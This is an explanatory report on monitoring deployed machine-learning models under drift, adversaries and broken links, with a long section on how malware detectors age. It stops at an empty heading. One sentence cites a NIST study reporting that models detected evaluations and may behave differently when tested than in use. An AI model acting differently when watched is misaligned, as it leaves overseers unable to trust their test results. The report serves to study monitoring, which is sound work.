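# Continuous evaluation and monitoring of deployed machine learning models in adversarial or disconnected settings

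## How a deployed model is measured, monitored and replaced

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers collect past cases with known answers, such as emails labelled as spam or legitimate, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match those answers well enough. The model is deployed when an organisation starts using it on new cases. Continuous evaluation means repeatedly measuring the deployed model's performance on fresh data or fresh tests. Monitoring is broader and covers any measurement of a system in use, including error rates, response times and signs of attack.

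Deployed models need monitoring because the world changes and a model usually doesn't change unless someone updates it. For a bank or an online shop, the main difficulty is noticing the change in time and deploying a better model. This is harder in adversarial and disconnected settings. In an adversarial setting, someone studies the system and changes their behaviour to defeat it, as writers of malicious software do with virus scanners. In a disconnected setting, the link between the system and its maintainers is weak, intermittent or absent, as it can be for satellites, drones and computers on isolated networks. Engineers in both settings adapt the methods used in ordinary settings.

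### Why a test before release is not enough

Before release, engineers set aside some of their labelled data (cases with known correct answers) and score the model on them. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, state that for this score to remain accurate, new cases must come from the same distribution as the training data. This means that both the mix of inputs and the relation between input and answer must stay the same. A new hospital scanner or a flu season breaks this condition. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule, can rank two versions of a model on equal terms, but they have the same weakness because their cases become outdated.

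Systems that generate text or images are harder to evaluate. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that such a system can give different outputs for the same input, and that a controlled test cannot reproduce the variety of real use. It also cites cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated, which suggests they may behave differently in a test than afterwards.

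### The ordinary cycle

Teams usually monitor and update a deployed model in a repeating cycle. The system logs its inputs and outputs, and labels for at least a sample of the logged cases come from people or from later events. Analysts compare the error rate on the labeled cases with a baseline, normally the rate at release. If the gap passes a threshold, an engineer gets an alert and looks for the cause. If the model is at fault, the team retrains it on newer data and tests the new version. They release it to a small share of users, then to everyone, and restore the old version if the new one has problems.

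Logging determines what anyone can find out later about a deployed model. A useful record holds the input, the output, the model's confidence, the time and the model's version. Without the version, nobody can tell whether an error came from the old model or its replacement. Observability is how well such records let engineers work out what a system did and why. Telemetry is the records that a system sends back to its maintainers. Rao and colleagues report two common obstacles. Large systems scatter their logs over many machines, and logs detailed enough to explain a failure often contain private information about users.

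The labels needed to measure a deployed model's error rate are hard to get. Some arrive late. A bank learns whether it was right to approve a loan only when the borrower repays or defaults, and it never learns what would have happened with the loans it refused. Other labels require an expert to examine each item. The time between an output and its correct answer is called the label delay, and the error rate is unknown during that time.

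Labelling is expensive, so labelled samples are small and the measurements based on them are imprecise. Suppose a reviewer labels 100 random cases and finds that the model got 90 right. The standard formula for a 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured accuracy and n the number of cases. Here the margin is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or about 0.06, so the true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere from 84% to 96%. If the model gets 85 out of 100 right in next month's sample, it may have got worse, or the sample may have contained harder cases. Because the margin shrinks only with the square root of n, cutting it to one point takes about 3,500 labels. Measuring performance on rare events takes even more. If one case in a hundred is an attack, a reviewer must label about 10,000 cases to collect 100 attacks, and the measured share of attacks caught still has a margin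 of several points.

### Two kinds of drift, and a test for one of them

Because labels are scarce, most monitoring teams also watch the inputs, which are plentiful. Drift means change over time. Data drift is a change in the distribution of the inputs X, so that P_old(X) ≠ P_new(X). For example, a spam filter starts to receive more mail in Spanish. Concept drift is a change in the right answer Y for a given input, so that P_old(Y | X) ≠ P_new(Y | X). For example, a message about a missed parcel was once usually genuine but now usually comes from a fraudster. The two can occur together or separately.

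A two-sample test checks for data drift. The analyst takes one sample of inputs from the reference period and another from a recent period, such as this week, then estimates how often two samples from the same distribution would differ at least as much as these do. If that would happen less than 5% of the time, the analyst rejects the hypothesis of no change (H₀: p = q) in favor of H₁: p ≠ q, where p is the old distribution and q is the new one.

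The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is the classic choice for a single numerical input. If F_p(z) is the share of old values at or below z, and F_q(z) is the same share for new values, the test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves, Z = sup |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|. For example, if 60% of last year's card payments were under £50 and only 45% of this week's are, the gap at £50 is 0.15, so Z is at least 0.15. Whether that counts as drift depends on the sample size. At the 5% level, with n values in each sample, the threshold is roughly 1.36 × √(2/n): about 0.19 for 100 values, 0.06 for 1,000 and 0.006 for 100,000. A gap of 0.15 is therefore below the threshold with 100 values but well above it with 1,000. With 100,000, a difference of less than one percentage point is enough to trigger an alarm, so a busy website will get one nearly every day.

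Images and text have thousands of dimensions, which makes direct comparison slow and statistically weak. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways around this on two standard sets of small images, altered with noise, class imbalances and other changes. The methods first compressed each image into a few numbers and then tested those. One option was a single test on all the numbers together, and another was a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the K numbers, with an alarm only if at least one p-value fell below the stricter threshold α/K, the Bonferroni correction for running K tests. Using the outputs of an already trained classifier as the compressed form gave the best results.

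### What a drift alarm shows about accuracy

A successful test establishes that the inputs changed, but not that accuracy fell. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then fed it digits that they had blurred, shifted sideways or overlaid with a zigzag. All the changes are visible to the eye, but only the sideways shift, arguably the mildest to a person, consistently hurt the network's performance. In a second experiment, on photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest fog consistently hurt performance.

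Conversely, if the meaning of an input changes while its frequency stays the same, errors increase but every comparison of inputs looks normal. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* examined X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged and found that performance figures alone were a poor guide to whether the data had drifted. It also found that drift detection depended heavily on sample size and patient characteristics. A hospital that wants to know both input drift and accuracy therefore has to measure them separately.

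When a drift alarm is correct, the engineer still has to find the cause. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, gives the example of an online shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. Page visits by younger users suddenly drop, and the drift alarm goes off. If a marketing campaign for older shoppers has skewed the traffic for a week, the engineer should wait. If a rival's sale has changed how younger customers behave, the engineer should retrain the model. If someone has changed a data format upstream, the engineer should fix the pipeline, because retraining would fit the model to corrupted data. The engineer can tell these causes apart only by checking records from outside the model, such as the marketing calendar and the pipeline's error logs. Engineers stop reading alarms that keep turning out to be harmless.

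In general, no calculation can recover a model's accuracy from unlabelled data alone. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without assumptions about the classifier, accuracy on new data can be identified only if the assumptions about the shift determine how inputs relate to answers in that data.

Suppose a disease affects 20% of a clinic's patients, and a model diagnoses it from one symptom, which 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy have. Out of 100 patients, the model flags 26 (18 sick and 8 healthy) and misses 2 sick patients, for an error rate of 10%. One month it flags 50 out of 100. Three different changes could explain the increase, and the unlabelled records would be identical in each case. First, there may be an outbreak. Half the patients are now sick, but the symptom is as common among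 the sick and among the healthy as before, so the error rate is still 10%. Garg and colleagues call this by its standard name, label shift. Second, local doctors may have begun to refer more people with the symptom, each of whom has the same chance of being sick as before. This is covariate shift, and the error rate rises to about 17%. Third, a harmless virus that causes the same symptom may be spreading. In that case 20 of the 100 patients are still sick, but the model now flags 32 healthy people, and the error rate rises to 34%.

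Any estimate of accuracy made without labels therefore depends on an assumption about how the data have changed. An evaluator with good reason to assume covariate shift or label shift can reweight the old labelled cases to resemble the new population and calculate the expected accuracy. Garg and colleagues also offer a practical method, average thresholded confidence. If the model got 10% of its validation cases wrong, the method sets a confidence threshold that 10% of the validation cases fall below. The share of new cases below the same threshold is the estimated error rate. On their benchmarks, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods, but they say it must fail on some shifts. It is also weak against an adversary, who will look for inputs on which the model is confident and wrong.

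More recent work partly addresses the problem. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that existing label-free monitors have no guarantee against false alarms when a shift is harmless. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an observed shift on old labelled data and models population changes separately from pipeline faults. In tests with simulated faults, this separation generally improved estimates of the model's current performance and of how much a repair would improve it.

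### Checking every day without crying wolf

A team that does have a stream of labels faces a different problem, because frequent testing raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the team tests a healthy model every day, and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false alarms in 30 days is 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21, so the team has a 79% chance of at least one. A simple correction divides the 5% among the 30 days, which leaves about 0.17% for each. This keeps the chance of any false alarm during the month to at most 5%, but each alarm now requires stronger evidence, so real deterioration takes longer to detect. The team must also decide in advance how many days it will test.

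Sequential tests solve this by controlling the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the monitor. They work like a gambler who starts with £1 and bets each day that the model's errors will be high, at odds that are fair or worse for the gambler if the model is healthy. Under those odds, the gambler's expected wealth never grows, whatever the betting strategy. Ville's inequality, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) sets out as the formal basis for continuous monitoring, then limits the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches £1/α to at most α. For α = 5%, the threshold is £20. Reaching it is strong evidence that the model is no longer healthy, and the guarantee holds no matter how often anyone checks.

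Podkopaev and Ramdas turned this into a procedure with three steps:

1. From a labelled sample at release, compute an upper bound U on the model's original error rate.
2. As new labels arrive, recompute a lower bound L_t on its error rate since deployment, using a method that stays valid at every time t.
3. Raise the alarm once L_t > U + ε, where ε is the deterioration that the owner is willing to tolerate.

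If the true error rate never exceeds the original by more than ε, the probability that this monitor ever raises an alarm is at most a chosen δ. It measures errors, not inputs, so harmless shifts do not trigger it. In a simulation with up to 1,000 observations, an ordinary confidence bound set for a 10% false-alarm rate soon exceeded that rate when checked repeatedly, while the sequential bound stayed within it.

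The guarantee limits false alarms but not the delay in detecting a real problem. When conditions may drift, L_t tracks the average error rate since deployment, so a long period of low error dilutes a recent rise. If a model errs on 5% of cases for 300 days and then on 15%, the average takes another 300 days to reach 10%. To avoid this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test every day and acting on the first alarm from any of them. This weakens the guarantee, which then ensures only that the expected wait before the first false alarm is at least 1/δ days, or 1,000 days for δ = 0.001.

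Labels remain the bottleneck, and Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, try to stretch them. A second model labels the plentiful unlabelled cases. The few true labels then reveal how far those machine-made labels lead the estimate astray, and the monitor subtracts the difference:

estimated error = (error on unlabelled cases, by machine-made labels) + (true error − error by machine-made labels, both on the labelled cases)

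The estimate is correct on average even if the second model is poor, but a good second model makes it less noisy. In an image test with one true label and fifteen machine-made labels per step, the error rate passed the tolerated limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and a monitor that used only the true labels at about step 800, while a monitor with no true labels never raised one. In a test on a question-answering language model, the error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500 and the true-label monitor at about step 530. The combined monitor was faster in both tests, but most of the delay remained. The experiments also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which many operators would consider high.

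Applied work is beginning to use such methods. For example, *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) applies them to deployed models of loan risk. Practice elsewhere lags well behind, and even *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* uses simple thresholds instead in its evaluation.

### Retraining, release and rollback

Once the engineers have traced an alarm to the model, they must decide what to train on. Recent cases match present conditions but are few, and the more plentiful older cases may be out of date. The engineers then need to test the candidate model on recent labelled cases, to see whether it fixes the problem, and on the old benchmark, to see whether it has become worse at anything the previous version did well.

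A candidate model that passes its tests can still fail in use, so careful teams introduce it gradually. In a shadow deployment, the new model runs beside the old one on real inputs, but nobody acts on its outputs. This reveals crashes, slow responses and cases where the two models disagree, which are the most useful to label. It cannot reveal how users or attackers would respond to the new model's decisions, because they never see those decisions.

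A staged release gives the new model to a small share of users or machines first. It is also a statistical test, so it takes time to collect enough data. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and the new version handles 5% of them, or 50. At a healthy error rate of 5%, it would make two or three mistakes a day, and at 15%, seven or eight. One day of data can mislead, but after four days the expected counts are 10 and 30, and the difference is easy to see if the labels arrive promptly.

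If the new version does worse, the team rolls back to the earlier one. That works only if someone has kept the old model and the software that prepares its inputs. Rolling back also restores the old model's weaknesses, including those that prompted the update.

There is little research on how well methods for measuring, monitoring and replacing deployed models work. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry publications. Rollback frequency, recovery time and retraining frequency each appeared as a measure in only one of them.

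### Update time, and what it buys

The time from the appearance of a new problem to a corrected model in use is the update time. It is a sum:

update time = detection + transfer + labelling + retraining + testing + delivery

Transfer means moving records from where the model runs to the people who maintain it, and delivery means moving the new model back, including any staged release. Some steps can overlap, so the sum is an upper limit on how long a well-run cycle takes. Its terms also show which steps are most worth shortening. If labelling takes 120 of 180 days, a team that cuts retraining from ten days to an hour still waits about 170 days.

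The longer a degraded model stays in use, the more errors it makes. Suppose a change in the world raises the error rate of the earlier system, which makes 1,000 decisions a day, from 5% to 15%. That adds 100 errors a day, or 18,000 over a 180-day cycle and 600 over a 6-day cycle.

The comparison assumes that the update works. Suppose the 6-day cycle delivers a model that lowers the error rate only to 10%. Over the same 180 days, the system makes 600 extra errors before the update and 8,700 after it. If the new model is no better than the old one, the total is 18,000 again, and the faster cycle has not reduced errors. A shorter update time shows that updates are delivered faster, but showing that the model improved requires labelled cases scored before and after the update.

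### The state of practice

Research on monitoring relies mostly on laboratory tests. Of the 136 publications that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 52.9% tested their proposals in the laboratory or on toy cases, 23.5% offered no real evaluation, and 13.2% reported an evaluation in industry. Nearly half described monitoring that works without true labels and is limited by their absence. In medicine, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after deployment.

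Naveed and colleagues left out large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The NIST study by Rao and colleagues, published in March 2026, concentrates on generative systems of that kind. Its authors held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees from government, industry, universities and civil society, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted what they heard and read into six categories of monitoring:

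- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operations: does the service stay available and consistent?
- human factors: how do people interact with the system, and is it transparent to them?
- security: where is it open to attack and misuse?
- compliance: does it follow the relevant laws and rules?
- large-scale impacts: what does it do to people and society more widely?

The gaps participants named closely match the steps of the cycle. They had no trusted standards for what to measure or how, and few high-quality sets of correct answers to measure against. They were unsure how to set baselines, or how large a deviation should trigger action. They found drift hard to detect and logs hard to assemble. Developers often cannot see how their customers use a model, customers cannot see inside it, and neither side has a settled way to report incidents to the other. How often to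 run checks was also an open question; one attendee asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Another wanted to know how to monitor a system in an air-gapped environment, with no connection to outside networks.

The study is a catalogue of what practitioners said, drawn from notes and sorted by hand. It does not measure how often each gap leads to a failure, or whether closing it would help. Still, when specialists from many organisations lack agreed baselines and correct answers, it is reasonable to ask how the owner of a deployed system knows that it "remains accurate".

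### An adversary, and a broken connection

The methods described so far depend on the past being some guide to the future and on records and repairs travelling freely. An adaptive adversary, who watches how a system responds and adjusts, undermines the first assumption. Unlike customers, whose habits change for their own reasons, an attacker changes tactics in response to the model and moves towards the cases it gets wrong. This is one reason why security classifiers can go out of date quickly. Retraining on last month's attacks prepares the model for tactics that attackers may have abandoned, and a high score on old attacks may mean only that nobody uses them any more. Attackers can also target the monitor. Rabanser and colleagues note that compressing inputs before a test can make many different inputs look alike, so the data can shift while the compressed version stays the same. They thought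 this very unlikely to happen by accident and did not offer their method as a defence against someone who causes it deliberately. Where labels come from user reports, an attacker can falsify those too.

A broken connection lengthens the update time by delaying both the detection of a problem and its repair. An edge device, a machine such as a drone or satellite that runs the model itself instead of calling a data centre, may have to store its telemetry until the next contact and then send only part of it. Until then, its maintainers cannot detect a problem, however good their statistics. They also cannot tell whether a device that reports nothing is healthy, faulty or lost. Once they have a new model, they need a link to send it. In the system with 100 extra errors a day, waiting ten days to send the records and another ten to receive the new model would add 2,000 errors, even if the work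 in between took no time. In war, an opponent can cause the disconnection by jamming the link, and so control how long the wait lasts.

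## Malware detectors: how quickly they go out of date

Malware is software written to do harm, for example by stealing passwords or encrypting a victim's files for ransom. Antivirus companies use classifiers to find it because new files arrive much faster than people can study them. *Trident* (Saul, Chia et al., 2026) cites Microsoft's report that it blocked 4.5 million new malware files every day in 2025. The paper also cites evidence that malware developers upload early versions to public scanning services, read the results, and revise the code until no scanner flags it.

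Malware detection is the best-measured case of a classifier with an adaptive adversary. The files are plentiful and most are dated, so researchers can train a detector on one year's files and measure how its performance changes on files from later years.

### Two ways to overrate a detector

Two figures describe a detector's mistakes. Recall is the share of malware that it catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that really are malware. Most studies combine them into the F1 score:

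F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both are high. A detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 gets 0.18, not 0.5.

Published malware detectors have reached F1 scores of up to 0.99. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that two common testing habits inflate such figures. One is ignoring when samples appeared. In cross-validation, a standard laboratory test, researchers shuffle the samples, split them into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, then repeat until each part has been the test. Malware comes in families of closely related variants. Suppose a new family with 200 variants appears in November 2016. After shuffling, about 180 of them land in the training data, and the detector easily recognises the other 20. A detector trained before November would have had no examples of the family to learn from.

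A detector's score can also be misleading when the malware comes from an older collection than the harmless apps. The detector can then do well by telling old apps from new ones, for instance by checking whether an app uses a recently introduced Android function.

The other habit is to test on far too high a proportion of malware, which can raise the F1 score without any change to the detector. Suppose a detector catches 70% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malware, it catches 70 and raises 45 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.65. If 900 are malware, it catches 630 and raises only 5 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.82.

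Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a fair test. Every training sample must be older than every test sample. Within each test period, malware and harmless apps must come from the same dates. The share of malware in the test must be close to the share in real use. On 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, training on older apps and testing on newer ones cut one detector's F1 from 0.91 to 0.58 and another's from 0.83 to 0.32.

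### Four years without an update

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on a larger scale in an extended version of *TESSERACT*. They took 259,230 Android apps, dated January 2014 to December 2018, from the public archive AndroZoo. About 10% were malware, in line with most estimates of the real share. They trained two detectors, Drebin and DeepDrebin, on the 2014 apps and tested them, without updating them, on the apps from each month of 2015 to 2018. Both detectors read an app's files without running it and record which of 10,000 features are present, such as a permission to send text messages. Drebin then adds up the weights of the features it finds, while DeepDrebin feeds the same features into a neural network.

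Drebin had an F1 of 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84 when the apps' dates were shuffled, but 0.47 and 0.36 when the dates were in order. Kan and colleagues describe the loss as up to 50%, which matches the drops of 38 and 48 percentage points. When they shuffled the dates and also made 90% of the training and test apps malware, both detectors scored 0.98.

A single score for four years doesn't show when a detector failed, and monthly scores are awkward to compare. The TESSERACT researchers therefore introduced a measure called area under time, or AUT, which is the average height of the performance curve over the test period:

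AUT(P, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [P(k) + P(k + 1)]/2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Here P(k) is the score in month k, usually F1, and N is the number of months. Each term is the average of the scores from two neighbouring months. For monthly scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, the terms are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, and the AUT is their average, 0.75. A detector that scored 1 every month would have an AUT of 1.

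Over the 48 months, Drebin's AUT was 0.50 and DeepDrebin's was 0.49. Drebin's yearly figures were 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39, so most of the decline came in the first two years. Drebin's AUT also rose and fell over shorter periods. It was 0.75 in the first three months, 0.31 at the start of the third year, 0.55 late in the fourth and 0.14 in the final three months. An operator who checked the detector in a good quarter could easily have concluded that it had recovered. DeepDrebin, a neural network, did better than Drebin in the second year but worse in the third, and the researchers withdrew their earlier suggestion that neural networks age better.

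Most of the errors were missed malware. Drebin missed 13,251 malicious apps over the four years and raised 3,201 false alarms. Retraining it on the same 2014 apps, but with 55% malware instead of 10%, cut the misses to 10,409 but increased the false alarms to 12,053. Its AUT rose only from 0.50 to 0.51.

Android malware detectors seem to go out of date unusually quickly. Kan and colleagues also tested a Windows malware detector, which had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months in 2017 and 2018, and a PDF malware detector, which had an AUT of 0.97 over ten weeks in 2012. They suggest that Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android, though ten weeks may be too short for drift to appear.

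TESSERACT measures the combined effect of attackers' efforts and ordinary software change, so it doesn't show how much each contributes to the decline. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) cites an earlier study of Android apps in which changes in harmless apps contributed very little to the drift, which suggests that most of it came from changes in malware. But malware also changes when its developers fix bugs or add functions, and none of the malware in these datasets was written to evade Drebin in particular. An attacker with access to a specific detector could probably make it fail sooner.

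### Paying experts for labels

The obvious remedy is to retrain on a schedule. Kan and colleagues retrained both detectors every month on all the apps seen so far, with correct labels, and AUT rose to 0.79 for Drebin and 0.82 for DeepDrebin. They treat these scores as an upper limit because someone would have to label every app. They cite an estimate that an average company can examine about 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, producing the 201,490 labels in this experiment, which covered four years of apps, would take almost seven years.

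Active learning requires fewer labels because experts label only the samples most likely to improve the model. Each month, the detector classifies the new apps, and experts label those it classified with the least confidence. Engineers then add these apps to the training data and retrain the detector. The table shows the benefits and drawbacks of each remedy over 48 months. "Quarantined" apps are those the detector set aside instead of classifying.

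| Remedy | Apps labelled | Apps quarantined (Drebin / DeepDrebin) | AUT, Drebin | AUT, DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Label 1% a month | 1,993 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Label 5% a month | 10,052 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Label 10% a month | 20,127 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Label 25% a month | 50,355 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Label everything | 201,490 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
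| Decline uncertain apps | 0 | 29,391 / 35,127 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The study's most useful result for a defender with a limited budget is that labelling 1% of the apps gave nearly half the improvement of labelling all of them. Those 1,993 labels would take the average company about 25 days of work, spread over four years.

*DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites an upper estimate of 10,000 new apps a day on Google Play. Labelling even 1% of them would mean labelling 100 a day, which is more than the average company can do. It is also unclear how much the choice of samples matters. Saul and colleagues report that in earlier work on Windows malware, labelling a random 1% a month did about as well as more complex ways of choosing samples.

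### Declining to classify

A detector can also set aside the cases it is likely to get wrong for an expert to review. These cases are hard to identify because a classifier's confidence is a poor guide when the data have changed. A two-class detector must divide 100% between "malware" and "harmless", so it may be 95% confident that an app is harmless even when the app resembles nothing in its training data.

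*Transcending Transcend* (2020) describes a method called Transcendent, which builds on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that compares each new case with past cases whose labels are known. The version that Kan and colleagues used works roughly as follows:

1. The engineers split the labelled apps into a training set and a calibration set, and train the detector on the training set only.
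2. They choose a measure of how unusual an app is for a given class. For Drebin, this can be based on the app's distance from the boundary between the classes. For DeepDrebin, it comes from the network's output probabilities.
3. They calculate this measure for every calibration app, relative to the app's true class.
4. When a new app arrives, the detector predicts a class. The p-value is the share of calibration apps in that class that are at least as unusual as the new one.
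5. If the p-value is below a threshold chosen for that class, the app goes into quarantine. Otherwise, the prediction stands.

Suppose the detector labels a new app harmless, and only 12 of 1,000 harmless calibration apps are as unusual as this one. The p-value is 0.012, which is below a threshold of 0.05, so the app goes to an expert. Because the method calculates a separate p-value for each class, it can show that an app fits neither class well, which the detector's own probabilities cannot show.

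The threshold also determines how many apps the experts must review. If new apps resembled the calibration apps, about 5% would fall below a threshold of 0.05. As apps change, more fall below it, so the experts' queue tends to grow. An attacker can avoid the queue by making malware look like a typical harmless app, so that it gets a high p-value and passes.

In Kan and colleagues' test, rejection set aside roughly 15% of the apps for Drebin and 17% for DeepDrebin. AUT improved, but only modestly for Drebin, and the score leaves out the rejected apps, which were probably the hardest to classify. The results were better for a DeepDrebin trained on 20% malware. Its AUT over the first 24 months was 0.80 with rejection, compared with 0.79 when experts labelled a quarter of all apps. Rejection postponed the decline but left the 2014 model unchanged, and AUT over 48 months was 0.64 with rejection,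 compared with 0.80 with labelling.

McFadden and colleagues tried to combine these decisions in one model. Their system, DRMD, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. It can classify each app as harmless or as malware, or reject it. It receives a reward for a correct classification and a penalty for a wrong one. Both are ten times as large for malware, which makes up about a tenth of the data, and both are larger for recent apps than for old ones. The system also receives a small reward for rejecting an app it would have misclassified and a large penalty for rejecting one it would have classified correctly. Experts can then label the rejected apps for retraining.

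The researchers tested DRMD on the apps from 2014 to 2018 and on 159,839 newer ones from 2021 to 2023. They compared it with the best of three conventional detectors in each setting and expressed AUT on a scale from 0 to 100. The average gains, with their standard deviations across settings, were:

- 5.18 ± 5.44 points for classification alone
- 14.49 ± 12.86 points with rejection
- 10.06 ± 10.81 points with rejection and active learning

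DRMD's results varied widely between individual settings, from about 11 points worse than the best conventional detector to about 43 points better. Its largest gain came on the newer apps with a compact set of 379 features, where it scored 54 and its best rival, allowed to reject as many apps, scored 11. On the older apps with Drebin's features and 400 labels a month, DRMD scored 73 and the best rival about 82. DRMD therefore gained most where the conventional detectors had nearly failed, and could do worse than them where they had good features and plenty of labels. The researchers ran each setting only once, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

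### Retraining only after an alarm

Monthly retraining is wasteful if nothing has changed, so the alternative is to monitor incoming files and retrain when they start to look different. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compared these two policies, along with no retraining, in 400 experiments. They used four types of model and 23,190 Android malware samples from five families, sorted by date into batches of 50.

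They tried three alarms, none of which needs labels. The most successful used a one-class support vector machine, a model that draws a boundary around the bulk of one batch. The program counts how many samples fall outside the boundary for each one inside. If this ratio changes by more than a set amount in a later batch, the program raises an alarm, retrains the classifier and draws a new boundary. Another alarm groups neighbouring batches into clusters and checks whether the clusters have become more or less distinct. The third is a two-sample test, of the kind used for ordinary data drift. These are the results for a small neural network, which did best under regular retraining:

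| When the model was retrained | Mean accuracy | Reduction in retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | 100% |
| After a two-sample alarm | 93.8% | about 69% |
| After a clustering alarm | 94.8% | about 58% |
| After a one-class alarm | 94.9% | about 65% |
| At every batch | 96.7% | 0% |

Over 100 batches, the one-class alarm would lead to about 35 retrainings instead of 100. Berruz Chungata and colleagues stress that its accuracy was within 2% of regular retraining, but it made errors in 5.1% of cases, about one and a half times the 3.3% for regular retraining.

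Several features of the experiment make the results look better than a defender should expect. The models had to tell one malware family from another, not malware from harmless apps. Half of each test, the samples from the comparison family, never changed. The researchers also tuned the models on the test data, because the batches were too small to set any samples aside for tuning, and they describe the results as an upper bound. A retrained model learned from 30 samples in a batch and was tested on the other 20, which assumes that correct labels are available immediately. The comparison between policies is still informative because all of them had most of these advantages, but the accuracies don't predict how well a deployed detector would perform.

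An alarm is useful only if it goes off when accuracy is about to fall. Kalný and colleagues tested this on Windows malware from the EMBER2024 dataset. They retrained simple rule-based models every two months, measured how much the rules had changed, and correlated that change with the loss of accuracy in the next period (1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). When the models distinguished between malware families, the best measure of change had an average correlation of 0.42, and results for individual families ranged from 0.09 to 0.81. Transcendent's rejection rate, used as an alarm in the same test, averaged 0.23.

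When the task was to distinguish a malware family from harmless files, which is closer to real detection, the signals were weaker and their correlations sometimes had opposite signs for different families. One measure had a correlation of 0.8 for one family and −0.85 for another. A single alarm threshold for all malware is therefore likely to miss some losses of accuracy and trigger some unnecessary retraining. Retraining on a schedule takes more resources but doesn't depend on an accurate alarm.

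### Features that change more slowly

All these remedies are designed for a detector that will go out of date. Saul and colleagues instead looked for signs of malware that are harder for attackers to change. An attacker can alter a file's size, text or structure without affecting what the program does, but changing its behaviour, such as how it hides or restarts itself, takes more work. Security companies record behaviour by running a suspicious program in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no damage. The resulting reports are long and irregular, and earlier models did not handle them well.

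Their system, Trident, gives the reports to a large language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini was a poor detector on its own, catching 96.2% of the malware in a test on 1,000 reports but also flagging 8.8% of the harmless files. The researchers therefore asked it to write detection rules based on 4,307 known malware samples, and they discarded every rule that flagged any of 7,006 harmless files. One discarded rule looked for the suspicious-sounding behavior of changing a computer's internet proxy settings, and it matched 158 of the harmless files. Of 13,998 rules, 8,648 passed this and other checks.

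Trident then takes a majority vote of the rules, Gemini's own reading of the report, and a conventional decision-tree model that examines the file without running it. The researchers built the system on data from September 2019 and tested it on data from the following 12 months.

| Detector | Recall | F1 | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, never updated | 93.6% | 0.966 | 0.10% |
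| Decision tree, updated monthly | 95.8% | 0.978 | 0.08% |
| Trident, never updated | 96.4% | 0.982 | 0.03% |

For the first nine months, the decision tree that was never updated missed less than 5% of the malware from families in its training data, but in the last two months it missed about 15%. The rules, with Gemini deciding the uncertain cases, missed between 3% and 7% throughout. They did badly mainly on programs that crashed in the sandbox, or that detected it and showed no malicious behavior. Attackers can exploit this weakness, though the decision tree helped with these programs. Running a file in a sandbox can also take five minutes or more, so a company would need a faster method for the easy cases.

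Trident's advantage over monthly updates is small. More than half of the test files were malware, which breaks TESSERACT's rules, but Trident raised so few false alarms that a realistic share of malware would change its F1 very little. A greater problem is that its false-alarm rate of 0.03% is based on only about ten false alarms among roughly 34,000 harmless test files.

The language model also creates a new form of the mixed-dates problem. Gemini's training data run to January 2025, years after the malware in the test appeared, so it may have learned about those samples. Saul and colleagues checked for this by having a later version of Gemini write new rules from 4,307 malware samples first seen in 2026. The rules caught 93.9% of 589 other samples from that year, close to the 94.2% that rules alone had caught in the main test, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation for the high recall.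 But the check included no new harmless files and tested new rules on malware from the same year, so it doesn't show how well the rules age.

### How reliable are the labels and dates?

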